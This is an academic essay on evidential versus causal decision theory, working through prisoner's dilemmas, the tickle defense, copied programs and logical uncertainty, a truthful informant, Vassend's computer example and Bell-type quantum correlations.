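In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Ahmed's version, Alice and Bob sit facing in opposite directions, each with $1,000 within reach. Each can leave the $1,000 (cooperate) or take it (defect), and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* player leaves their $1,000. Alice's payoffs are as follows.

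| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with Bob's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same by removing inessential features from Newcomb's problem. The forecast doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a forecast either, provided that the million depends on some process from which one *could* predict the choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica can be a poor one, and the easiest to find is another person in the same position. Bob and Alice therefore each serve as the other's predictor.

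A poor replica will do because EDT needs only a weak correlation. Let a be the probability that Bob cooperates given that Alice does, and b the probability that he defects given that she does. Then

V(cooperate) = a × $1,000,000

V(defect) = (1 − b) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating has the higher value when a + b − 1 is more than 0.001, that is, when the average of a and b is above 0.5005. If a and b are equal, EDT recommends cooperating when the probability that Bob makes the same choice as Alice is above 50.05 per cent.

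Lewis's general formula for the threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. If the larger prize were only $2,000, r would be 0.5, and Alice would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that Bob would make the same choice as her. The 50.05 per cent threshold is so low because the larger prize is much bigger than the smaller one. Lewis accepted that EDT and CDT both recommend defecting when the players are too different or r is too high.

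Using an average can also give odd results. Neal considers a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, which average 0.55. Cooperating is then worth $200,000 and defecting $101,000, so EDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even though a player who does so has an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing. He wonders whether everyone who claims to follow EDT would do the same in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the players were, because Alice will get her million or not regardless of what she does. He also used the comparison against people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to learn anything from, pointing out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". This is a problem for defenders of EDT who claim that the two theories never disagree about realistic common-cause problems. Neal reports that Bermúdez denies the puzzles are equivalent, because a player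 in a prisoner's dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other's choice. Neal replies that this dispute is about terminology and doesn't settle what Alice should do.

### Shared desires and shared reasoning

If Alice and Bob choose alike because of something they have in common, such as their upbringing, the causal graph has a familiar shape:

Alice's choice ← shared trait → Bob's choice

The tickle defense should therefore apply if the trait works through something Alice can notice in herself. Ahmed agrees, in a passage that Neal quotes, that if the trait gives both players an inclination to take the $1,000, and Alice already has good evidence of her own inclination, then she learns nothing more about Bob from her decision. But Ahmed thinks that she and Bob might instead share a "mechanism of deliberation". The defense would then require her to know which option her beliefs and desires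 lead to, and she can find that out only by deciding.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of pair. In one kind, each player cooperates with probability 0.8, and in the other, with probability 0.2. Once the kind of pair is fixed, the players' choices are independent. If Alice doesn't know which kind she is in, then

P(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

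P(Bob cooperates | Alice defects) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

EDT values cooperating at $680,000 and defecting at $321,000. Suppose the pairs differ in how strongly they feel drawn to the cash in front of them. If Alice notices a strong pull, Bob cooperates with probability 0.2 whatever she does, and if she notices none, he cooperates with probability 0.8. EDT then favours defecting by $1,000 in both cases. Suppose instead that everyone feels the same pull, and the pairs differ in whether they end up convinced by the dominance argument or by the argument from similarity. Alice then has nothing to notice in advance, and EDT still values cooperating at $359,000 more than defecting.

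Ahmed adds that knowing which way she was leaning partway through her deliberation wouldn't be enough for Alice. With these stakes, EDT will recommend defecting only if what she has left to learn would change the probability that Bob cooperates by less than 0.001. Even a strong leaning near the end, which might tell her almost everything, may not meet that condition.

Ahmed can consistently treat the smoking lesion differently, because his argument that a realistic lesion must act through desire has no counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma. A similar way of thinking is an obvious explanation for why two people in Alice's position would decide alike. The mental causation premise can therefore fail in an ordinary case, without a strange gene that influences people's decision rules.

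The correlation requires Alice to be ignorant of something. If she and Bob each had a private randomizer that came up "cooperate" 80 per cent of the time, and she knew this, she could learn nothing about his result from her own. Neal likewise says in a note that the factors common to both players must be incompletely known. Ahmed describes the shared mechanism as "chancy", but shared odds are not enough for a correlation. Alice must either be unsure of the odds, as in the earlier example, or think that she and Bob share the *outcome* of a chance process.

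### The false consensus effect

Ahmed argues that people commonly reason from their own case. He cites a finding from psychology, the *false consensus effect*, which is people's tendency to treat their own preferences as a sign of how common those preferences are. He argues that this tendency need not be irrational, despite its name. Alice belongs to the population she is wondering about, so if she knows little about the others, it is reasonable for her to treat herself as a sample of one.

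Economists have made a similar claim about games that people play only once. *Evidential equilibria* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2013) argues that standard game theory has difficulty explaining how people behave in prisoner's dilemmas, in elections and when contributing to public goods. Dhami and al-Nowaihi say the evidence suggests that people often treat their own actions as diagnostic of what others will do.

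Ahmed needs Alice to think that Bob's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as hers. A false consensus about *preferences* does not quite provide this. Alice knows before she chooses that she would like the $1,000. If this suggests that Bob would like it too, she already has the bad news, and the tickle defense works as usual.

People's expectations may also influence their choices. Someone who trusts strangers may cooperate *because* she expects them to. Cooperators would then expect more cooperation than defectors do, but she can notice her trust before she chooses, so acting on it gives her no new evidence about Bob. The psychological findings therefore make it plausible that ordinary people face choices on which EDT and CDT disagree, but we can't infer from them how many of these disagreements would remain if people examined their own beliefs first.

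### Neal's case for defecting

Neal agrees with Ahmed that the theories conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks defecting is rational. His players, Alice and Sue, are embezzlers who have each authorized a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. At the last moment, each can replace the payment she authorized with a payment of $1,000 to herself. They care only about money, they are about to flee to different countries, and neither will face such a choice again.

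Alice sees herself as a typical embezzler but doesn't know what fraction of embezzlers cooperate. Her own choice gives her some evidence about this fraction, and so about Sue. To measure it, Neal supposes that her prior beliefs are as strong as if she had watched 2n embezzlers make the same choice, with n cooperating and n defecting. Her own choice then counts as one more observation:

P(Sue cooperates | Alice cooperates) = (n + 1) / (2n + 1)

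P(Sue cooperates | Alice defects) = n / (2n + 1)

If she has in effect watched ten people, the probabilities are 6/11 and 5/11, and EDT values cooperating about $90,000 more than defecting. The gap shrinks as she learns about more people. Once her knowledge is equivalent to about 1,000 observations, EDT recommends defecting. In this example, knowledge of other people removes the conflict, and she could lack that knowledge even if she knew her own mind perfectly.

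Neal's main objection to cooperating is that this correlation is impersonal. A predictor in Newcomb's problem examines the individual agent, whereas Sue's choice is equally good evidence about Alice and any other embezzler of the same type. If a fraction q of a population cooperate and the players are paired at random, cooperators receive q × $1,000,000 on average, and defectors receive $1,000 more. Cooperating pays better on average only if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation, and people are paired within their groups. With two equal groups, in which 80 and 20 per cent cooperate, the averages are $680,000 for cooperators and $321,000 for defectors, as in the earlier example. But within each group, defectors still receive $1,000 more, and Alice can't choose her group. Neal suspects that our discomfort with defecting is a moral intuition, which conflicts with the assumption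 that the players care nothing for each other.

An evidentialist can accept these averages. Alice doesn't know what fraction of embezzlers cooperate, so for all she knows the population could be like either of Neal's groups. Comparing cooperators and defectors within a single population assumes the fraction is fixed, as a causal decision theorist does when she treats it as a state. The comparison therefore explains CDT's advice clearly but is unlikely to persuade someone who takes one box.

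Neal's voting example is harder for an evidentialist to accept. A liberal voter knows that she is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerant people tend to be liberals, and conscientious people tend to be conservatives. She believes that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way as she does, while others decide more impulsively. Her voting would suggest that other conscientious people, most of whom support the other candidate, are voting too. EDT therefore recommends that she stay at home. If her motives are purely selfish, CDT will probably recommend the same, because voting takes time and one vote hardly ever decides an election. Neal finds EDT's reason bizarre. The tickle defense can't remove that reason, because she already knows her politics and her character but doesn't know where a conscientious person's reasoning will lead.

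### An exact copy

Embezzlers resemble each other only loosely, but in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie, 1991) the other player is a computer replica of the narrator. He sits opposite a computer that models him and his surroundings so well that its screen looks like a mirror. He and the replica each have a CONFESS button and a DON'T button. If both push DON'T, he gains a million minutes of freedom, and if both push CONFESS, he gains a thousand. The other payoffs complete a prisoner's dilemma. He has already tested the replica by biting his tongue and waving his arms, and it matched him every time.

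Leslie thinks that he should push DON'T. Pushing it doesn't cause the replica to do the same, but it *ensures* that the replica will, which he calls "quasi-causation". On this view, the dominance argument wrongly treats the two choices as disconnected when they are almost certain to match. Lewis could reply that "ensuring" is only a new name for the correlation, and that Leslie's choice has no effect on which button the replica pushes. Leslie's term probably won't persuade a causal decision theorist, but the correlation alone is enough for EDT to recommend DON'T.

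Leslie also claims that if a replica is wrong 8 per cent of the time, it makes no difference to the choice whether the cause is an irregular electricity supply or a crude model. Under EDT, the cause could matter. If the crude replica copies only the narrator's desires, and he knows what they are, he may learn nothing more from his choice about what it will do. The replica with the irregular supply still copies his reasoning whenever the current is steady, so he can still learn something from his choice even if he knows his desires.

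A perfect copy presents the tickle defense with a sharper difficulty. Suppose that two copies of a deterministic computer program play against each other. Each has complete information about its own beliefs, desires and decision rule, and knows that the other's are identical:

act 1 ← state of program 1 ← original program → state of program 2 → act 2

The mental causation premise holds if we count the known rule as part of each program's state, and the transparency premise holds too. By the causal Markov condition, once the two states are known, neither act should be evidence about the other, so EDT should recommend defecting. Yet each program can be certain that the other will make the same choice.

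### Two calculators

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a short outline of Yudkowsky's theory, illustrates the same difficulty with an example that involves no choices. A calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows the exact physical state in which each calculator starts, but she has not done the multiplication. When she learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she concludes that the one on Venus does too. No signal has had time to pass between them, and she already knew everything that physically causes either display.

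Suppose she has narrowed the answer down to 56,088 and 56,808, which she considers equally likely. If K stands for her complete physical knowledge, then

P(Mars shows 56,088 | K) = 0.5

P(Venus shows 56,088 | K) = 0.5

P(both show 56,088 | K) = 0.5

Since K includes all the parents of both displays, and neither display causes the other, the Markov condition requires the last figure to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her credences violate the condition, but it would be foolish to change them, because if she treated the displays as independent, she would have to believe that two identical calculators had an even chance of giving different answers.

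The objective probabilities still satisfy the condition, since each calculator is certain to show 56,088 and events with probability 1 are independent of everything. Only the observer's credences violate the condition, because of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation that one knows completely. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the product, so her credences would not be correlated in this way. The smoker who had read two conflicting surveys also had correlated credences, but she was ignorant of a fact about the world, whereas the observer of the calculators knows all the relevant physical facts and hasn't done the multiplication.

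*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* proposes adding the answer to the graph as a variable:

Mars display ← result of 123 × 456 → Venus display

The Markov condition then holds again, because the displays are independent once we know the result. The new variable behaves much like an ordinary common cause. If the calculators occasionally made random errors, and two showed 56,088 while a third showed 56,086, we would take the majority as evidence of the correct product. But a product is not a physical event, so a graph that includes it no longer represents only physical causes.

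The copied programs are like the calculators. Before a program has finished deliberating, it may give cooperating and defecting equal probability while being certain that its copy will do the same as it does. EDT then values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000, so it recommends cooperating. Although the program knows all the physical causes of both acts, its limited computing power is enough to make the Markov condition fail, and the derivation depends on that condition.

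A smoker who has noticed her craving may also not have finished working out what she will do, but her uncertainty is harmless because the lesion doesn't depend on the result of her calculation, whereas the copy's act does depend on the result of the program's calculation.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* uses this difference to explain how Yudkowsky's theory can recommend both smoking and taking one box. The agent treats the starting point of her computation as known, including the value she places on smoking, which already gives her evidence about the gene, as in Eells's defense. She treats the output as open, along with everything that depends on it, including the predictor's forecast. An evidentialist who allows for logical uncertainty can give the same two answers without adopting the rest of the theory, provided the predictor runs the agent's reasoning or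 something close to it.

### An agent who knows her own policy

The correlation between copies could disappear if each knew the result of its own deliberation. Let a program's *policy* be the probability with which it chooses each act. Suppose that a program knows its policy, which is to cooperate 99 per cent of the time and otherwise defect at random. The small chance of defecting keeps the value of both acts defined. The copy has the same policy but uses different random numbers, so the probability that it cooperates is 0.99 whatever the first program does:

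V(cooperate) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(defect) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $991,000

EDT recommends defecting, so a program that follows EDT cannot keep this policy once it knows what its policy is. If the policy is instead to defect 99 per cent of the time, the values are $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. EDT again recommends defecting, which now matches the policy. A program that follows EDT and knows its own policy therefore defects against its copy, as CDT recommends.

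This extends the tickle defense from what the agent believes and desires to what she will decide. The extra knowledge costs her money, since two copies that usually defect receive about $11,000 each on average, compared with about $990,000 for two that usually cooperate. A program that follows EDT and hasn't yet worked out its policy would prefer to cooperate at once than to think further, much as a smoker who is unsure whether she has a craving may prefer not to check.

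The result also depends on the random numbers. If both copies use the same random numbers, they deviate from their usual act in the same games, and even a program that knows its policy has reason to cooperate. More generally, if the copies share their random numbers in a fraction s of games, cooperating raises the probability that the other copy cooperates by s. EDT recommends cooperating when s is above 0.001. Correlated accidents caused the same problem for Jeffrey's theory of ratifiable decisions.

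### Paying for good news

Self-prediction may also protect a program from someone who exploits its preference for good news. Suppose a program follows EDT and invests in a company. It assigns a probability of 0.4 per cent to a hidden scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher can find out whether there is a scandal and predict the program's behaviour from its source code. She sends it a letter asking for $1 million only if either there is a scandal or the program will pay when it gets the letter, but not both. She explains all of this in the letter.

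If the program pays, there is no scandal and it loses only the $1 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying does not prevent a scandal. A program that always pays gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so its average loss is 0.996 × $1 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or about $1.6 million. A program that always refuses gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and its average loss is $600,000.

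The tickle defense suggests how the program might avoid paying. Suppose the program can predict that it will pay. It then knows what the researcher predicted, so it can infer from the letter's arrival that there is no scandal. If this remained true when it considered refusing, refusing would save $1 million. It would therefore refuse, contrary to the prediction, so it can't be a program that predictably pays.

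The argument is weakest in its assumption about what would remain true if the program refused. A program that is certain it will pay has ruled out refusing, so it needs some way to reason about a case it considers impossible. It might suppose that the researcher made a mistake. But it might equally suppose that its own argument for paying was wrong and that the researcher foresaw this, in which case the letter came because there *is* a scandal.

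The choice between these suppositions is less arbitrary if the program rarely and randomly deviates from its policy. If the researcher can predict the policy but not the deviations, a program that usually pays can infer that there is no scandal even if it refuses. It would then do better to refuse, so only a policy of refusing is stable. If the researcher can also predict the deviations, refusing is always a sign of scandal, and EDT recommends paying even if the program knows its policy.

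Some proposed designs deliberately prevent a program from predicting its own acts. The program follows an extra rule that if it can prove that it will perform an act, it does something else. As long as its proofs are reliable, it can never prove what it will do, so it never has to evaluate an act that it has ruled out, and the values of its acts stay defined. It can still know that the researcher predicts correctly, so paying remains good news, and the program pays. If it could predict its own act, it might not pay.

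### How far the charge of incoherence reaches

Treutlein and Oesterheld's charge of incoherence relies on the premise that an agent learns nothing new about her beliefs and desires from her act. This is true of the copied programs when they cooperate. But it doesn't follow that the act is irrelevant to everything else those beliefs and desires produce, such as the same act by a copy.

Treutlein and Oesterheld do exempt problems in which the cause influences the decision rule, and copies share a rule as well as beliefs and desires. But this exemption doesn't explain why the programs' acts are correlated. Each program knows the rule, and in the chewing-gum case, knowing the rule was enough to remove the correlation. The programs don't know the result of applying the rule.

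A defender could insist that a rational agent has no logical uncertainty. The agent would then know her own act in advance, and the value of the other act would be undefined unless she allowed for random deviations. EDT would recommend defecting if her copy deviated independently, and cooperating if the two deviated together. Both descriptions are consistent, so the problem with copies is coherent even under this demanding standard of rationality.

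## Correlations that self-knowledge does not remove

A program playing against its copy can know all the physical causes of both acts and still find them correlated, because it has not finished computing. Unlimited computing power would not remove every such correlation. An agent with no logical uncertainty can still learn something true about herself or the future that preserves or creates a correlation between her act and a harm it does not cause.

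### A craving with two possible causes

In this invented example, a lesion and stress have nothing to do with each other, and each affects half the population. Either is enough to produce a craving. Only stress affects smoking: 90 per cent of people under stress smoke, and 10 per cent of everyone else. The graph is

lesion → craving ← stress → smoking

Of 4,000 people, 3,000 have the craving.

| People with the craving | Smoke | Abstain |
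|---|---|---|
| Lesion and stress | 900 | 100 |
| Lesion only | 100 | 900 |
| Stress only | 900 | 100 |

In the whole population, the lesion is equally common among smokers and abstainers, but among people with the craving it is more common in abstainers. Of the 1,900 smokers with the craving, 1,000 (53 per cent) have the lesion, compared with 1,000 of the 1,100 abstainers (91 per cent).

Something must have caused the craving. If the agent abstains, she is probably not under stress, so the lesion is probably the cause. When we know that an effect has occurred, evidence against one possible cause makes the other more likely, even if the two causes are unrelated. For example, if a car won't start, finding that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely.

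With the earlier cancer rates (0.9 with the lesion and 0.01 without it), an agent who has noticed her craving has a 0.48 probability of cancer if she smokes and 0.82 if she abstains. EDT therefore recommends smoking even if cigarettes are so expensive that smoking leaves her 20 units worse off, since smoking is then worth −67.8 and abstaining −81.9. CDT recommends abstaining at that price. Both theories recommended abstaining before she noticed the craving, so accurate self-knowledge has created a difference between their recommendations.

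This is consistent with the Markov condition, which guarantees independence only given *all* the parents of the act. Here the only parent of smoking is stress, not the craving. Suppose the agent also notices whether she is under stress. If she is, her probability of having the lesion is 0.5 whether she smokes or abstains. If she isn't, the lesion must have caused the craving, so she is certain to have the lesion whether she smokes or abstains. Once she knows every parent of her act, the act is independent of all its non-effects jointly, so it gives her no evidence about the lesion even when she also knows about the craving.

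Eells's metatickle covers this case if stress leads to smoking by changing what people believe or want, for example by making them want a break. A complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires would then include that wish. The example still counts against the simpler advice to look only for a craving. It also means we can't assume that each further piece of self-knowledge brings EDT closer to CDT.

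### Uncertainty about which causal theory is true

An agent who knows her own mind completely may still be unsure how the world works. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two theories about people with exactly her beliefs and desires. According to the first, 80 per cent of them have the lesion and 80 per cent smoke. According to the second, both figures are 20 per cent. In both theories, smoking and the lesion are independent and have no common cause.

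If she smokes, her credence in the first theory rises to 0.8, and if she abstains, it falls to 0.2. Therefore

P(lesion | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

P(lesion | abstain) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The mental causation premise is true under both theories, and transparency also holds. She knows all her beliefs, including that she is evenly divided between the theories, but this doesn't tell her which is right. The assumption that her *credences* satisfy the Markov condition fails, as it did for the smoker who had read two conflicting surveys.

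Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, frame the dispute in terms of a hidden state that may influence the act. They suggest an evidentialist might say that an act more likely in some hidden states than in others *should* tell the agent about the state, regardless of what causes what. Their example is a parasite that makes people fond of cats, so that stroking a kitten is a sign of infection. In the present case, the hidden state is the truth of a theory, which a person couldn't feel as an urge.

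The correlation arises only if the theories differ on both how common the lesion is and how often people like her smoke. If the smoking rates were 52 and 48 per cent under the two theories, and the lesion rates still differed as widely, smoking would raise her probability of having the lesion by only 0.024.

Strong confidence in one theory does not always remove the correlation. The earlier agent, who was 95 per cent sure of the mental causation premise, could disregard her remaining doubt because her act was not evidence about which mechanism was operating. Suppose instead that an agent gives 95 per cent credence to a theory on which one in ten people like her smoke and one in five have the lesion, and 5 per cent to a theory on which nine in ten smoke and four in five have it. Smoking would raise her credence in the second theory from 5 to 32 per cent, and her probability of cancer would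 be about 0.17 higher than if she abstained. EDT forbids smoking a cigarette worth 10 units when this difference exceeds 0.1. To remove the correlation, she needs evidence about other people, which she can't get through introspection.

### A truthful informant

Information that depends on the act itself is harder to deal with. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) describes an honest, all-knowing predictor who tells a smoker that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't smoke. Casper concludes that the tickle defense doesn't help, because a follower of EDT will abstain even with perfect self-knowledge.

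The figures from the first smoking illustration show why. Of the 2,600 people with a craving, 1,440 have the lesion and smoke, and 160 have no lesion and abstain. The informant's statement is true of these 1,600 people and false of the other 1,000. An agent who knows she has the craving and then hears the statement should be 90 per cent sure that she has the lesion. But all the smokers among the 1,600 have it, and none of the abstainers do. Smoking is therefore worth 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining −1. More detail about her beliefs and desires would change how likely she was to be in each group, but smoking would still mean that she had the lesion, as long as both acts were possible.

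If the informant can see the future, the statement is a common effect of the lesion and the act:

lesion → statement ← smoking

It creates a correlation just as the craving with two causes did. Knowing the parents of the act doesn't prevent this correlation, because the Markov condition doesn't cover cases where the agent also knows an *effect* of her act. The case would be different with an ordinary predictor who worked only from beliefs and desires that she also knew. If chance could still affect her decision, he would sometimes be wrong, so he couldn't guarantee that his statement was true. If her beliefs and desires fully determined her decision, a perfect reasoner could predict her own act too, which brings back the earlier problem of acts with probability zero.

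The informant must also avoid plainly predicting what the agent will do. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, points out that even a deterministic agent can falsify such a prediction by following the rule of doing the opposite of whatever she learns has been predicted. She can't use that rule against the informant's statement, because she doesn't know whether she has the lesion and so doesn't know which act would make the statement false. If a blood test revealed the lesion, the statement would become a prediction that she will smoke, and she could set out to defy it.

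Casper thinks she should smoke. He judges ways of deciding by which one a utility maximizer would want to commit to in advance, and by that standard he has a strong case. Suppose the informant makes his statement to everyone for whom it will be true. If all 2,600 people would abstain on hearing it, he can make it only to the 800 without the lesion, who each give up a cigarette. If they would all smoke, he can make it only to the 1,800 with the lesion. The same number of people have the lesion in both cases, so a policy of abstaining loses 8,000 units and prevents no cancer.

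Some evidentialists would not be troubled by advice not to smoke. Terence Horgan, whom Cavalcanti credits with first proposing the tickle defense, in 1981, granted that the defense fails if the gene gives smokers a tendency to choose smoking when they face this problem. He thought it would then be rational to stop, even though stopping doesn't cause good health.

Foreknowledge also raises questions for causal decision theorists. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) starts from Lewis's own exception to the Principal Principle, under which someone with a reliable crystal ball should trust it over the known chances. Price regards Newcomb problems as special cases of such evidence, in which the information is conditional on the agent's acts. If a crystal ball can override what we know about chances, why can't the informant override what we believe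 about causes? Price answers that causation itself is strange in these cases, so causal and evidential dependence still coincide. He recommends taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions, and would presumably tell the smoker to abstain, but he agrees with causal decision theorists about more realistic cases.

Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that foreknowledge poses no new problem for CDT, and that some of the supposed difficulties are problems for theories of what we should suppose when we imagine acting otherwise. The case of the smoker and the informant raises a difficulty of this kind. If she will in fact smoke, and we imagine her abstaining, we can either keep the lesion and make the informant's statement false, or keep the statement true and remove the lesion. Keeping the lesion is the natural choice if smoking doesn't affect it, and CDT then recommends smoking.

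### Leaving the computer alone

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*, 2022), Olav Benjamin Vassend argues against EDT with an example that needs no lesion, predictor or common cause of the act and the outcome. He says that, to a causal decision theorist, the tickle defense amounts to holding fixed the *confounders*, the factors responsible for a misleading correlation. He argues that this method still can't reproduce all causal reasoning.

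His everyday example is a computer that mostly works but sometimes freezes. The owner knows nothing about computers and has no repair shop nearby. She reasons that doing nothing won't change how the machine behaves, while tinkering will probably make it worse, so she should leave it alone. She doesn't need precise probabilities to reach this conclusion.

Vassend's formal model has a hidden component U and a second component X that usually matches it. The system works if and only if they match:

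U → X → system works ← U

Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is in each of its two states with probability 0.5 and that X matches it 90 per cent of the time. The system then works with probability 0.9. Forcing X into one state cuts the arrow from U to X, so they match only by chance and the probability falls to 0.5, whichever state she chooses. If she does something irrelevant, such as going to the cinema, the probability stays at 0.9.

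Vassend expresses the owner's two claims in evidential terms as follows:

P(works | leave alone) = P(works)

P(works | interfere) < P(works), for each way of interfering

These claims conflict because P(works) is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to perform each act. If one of them equals the average, the others cannot all be below it. If she gives herself a 10 per cent chance of interfering, P(works) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, so leaving the system alone raises her probability that it will work from 0.86 to 0.9. Conditioning on confounders doesn't help, because Vassend sees no plausible ones in this example. CDT can accept both claims because it starts from a probability for the undisturbed system and treats interference as a change to the causal graph.

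Vassend assumes only that agents' credences are consistent with some assignment of probabilities to their own acts, not that agents actually make such an assignment. But the two claims conflict only if at least one way of interfering has a probability above zero, so the proof needs that assumption too. An agent who is certain that she will leave the computer alone can accept both claims, provided that we treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Vassend does.

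EDT gives the right advice even to an undecided owner. If a working system is worth 1, leaving it alone is worth 0.9 and interfering is worth 0.5. Vassend accepts that an evidentialist can reach this ranking by including the act in the graph. He objects that she has to take her figures from a second probability distribution, which describes the undisturbed system, and that she has no evidential reason to keep two distributions. He adds that if she may use any causal reasoning she likes, she could set her probability of cancer given smoking equal to the causal probability, and she wouldn't need tickles.

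I think an evidentialist can resist the comparison between these two uses of causal reasoning.

A smoker who regards smoking as a sign of an undetected lesion would misreport her credences if she adopted the causal probability, but the computer owner in Vassend's example misreports nothing. Her computer malfunctions about once every three weeks, so she expects it to get through the next week with probability 2/3. Nobody tinkered with the computer during the weeks on record, so the record directly supports a probability *conditional on leaving it alone*. Her unconditional probability should be a little lower if she might tinker with it. Vassend finds it odd that this figure depends on what she expects to do, but it is not odd to trust a machine less when an amateur might open it. His example shows that EDT represents the owner's reasoning differently from CDT, not that EDT gives her bad advice.

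### Quantum correlations

Physics has correlations that, on standard accounts, no common cause screens off. Experimenters separate two entangled particles and measure each in one of several ways. The particles could give matching results simply by carrying matching instructions from their source. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (2012) separates correlations that such a local model can explain from those that violate the inequalities derived by the physicist John Bell. It argues that causal explanations of the violations require fine-tuning, meaning that the causal influences must have exactly the right strengths to stay hidden.

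*Bell inequality and common causal explanation in algebraic quantum field theory* (2012) requires a local common cause to screen off the two results from each other and to be independent of which measurements the experimenters choose. Any correlations explained by such a cause satisfy a Bell-type inequality, but the quantum correlations violate it.

Cavalcanti turns this into a decision. Alice in Amsterdam and Charlie in Brisbane each have a long row of boxes. Each box has a red and a green button, and pressing one releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1. For one pair of boxes, let r and g be the numbers on Alice's marbles and r′ and g′ those on Charlie's. The score is

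F = rr′ + rg′ + gr′ − gg′ = r(r′ + g′) + g(r′ − g′)

If all four numbers exist in advance, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so F is 2 or −2. If the numbers are also independent of which buttons people press, the average of F can't exceed 2. Entangled particles can produce an average of 2√2, or about 2.83. Alice may either take $1,000 or play, which pays $1,000,000 if the average is above 2.8.

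EDT recommends playing, because players nearly always win. According to Cavalcanti, CDT's advice depends on what Alice thinks lies behind the correlations.

| Hypothesis | Highest average by CDT's probabilities |
|---|---|
| The correlations have no cause | 2 |
| Causes act instantly at a distance | 2.83 |
| Earlier events fix both the button presses and the numbers ("superdeterminism") | 2 |
| The choice of button affects the past | 2.83 |

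Cavalcanti argues that *any* credence ε in the hypotheses with a limit of 2 creates a conflict, because Alice's causal expectation for the average is then at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε) and the host can set the winning score just above it. But this doesn't follow for an all-or-nothing prize, because the same hypothesis is true of every box. If ε = 0.05, the winning score is just above 2.79, and Alice should expect an average of about 2.83 with probability 0.95. Playing is therefore worth about $950,000 to her under CDT. The host can still create a conflict by changing the odds. If she stands to win $1 or lose $200, and ε is 0.01, the bet is worth about −$1.01 under CDT and almost $1 under EDT.

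Ahmed and Caulton make a similar argument in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*. They find that EDT and CDT conflict on three of eight hypotheses about the experiment, and extend the argument to anyone who gives any credence to one of the three. They concede that the many-worlds interpretation creates no conflict. In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper reply that these experiments are not Newcomb problems, because a causal decision theorist should consider all lawlike correlations, including any that have no cause. This is a sensible way to keep causal decision theorists from betting against well-tested physics, though it makes the theory less purely causal. It is less clear that the reply helps with superdeterminism, where the correlation does have a common cause.

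Cavalcanti adds that no agent could know the hidden variables even in principle, since she could use them to send signals faster than light. But the tickle defense only requires her to know what makes her press a button. Under superdeterminism, the correlation would hold even if she chose the button by measuring cosmic background radiation, so we have no reason to expect the common cause to work through her beliefs and desires.

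If the correlations have no cause, they threaten the defense less than they seem to. The correlation that no common cause screens off is between two results. Alice's choice of button alone gives her no information about Charlie's number. If it did, she could use it to send him a signal. The derivation needs the Markov condition to hold at the act, and a smoker's decision is more like a choice of button than like a result. It would be like a result only if an unnoticed quantum event in her brain made the difference in her decision, and that event would then be a cause of her act separate from her beliefs and desires.
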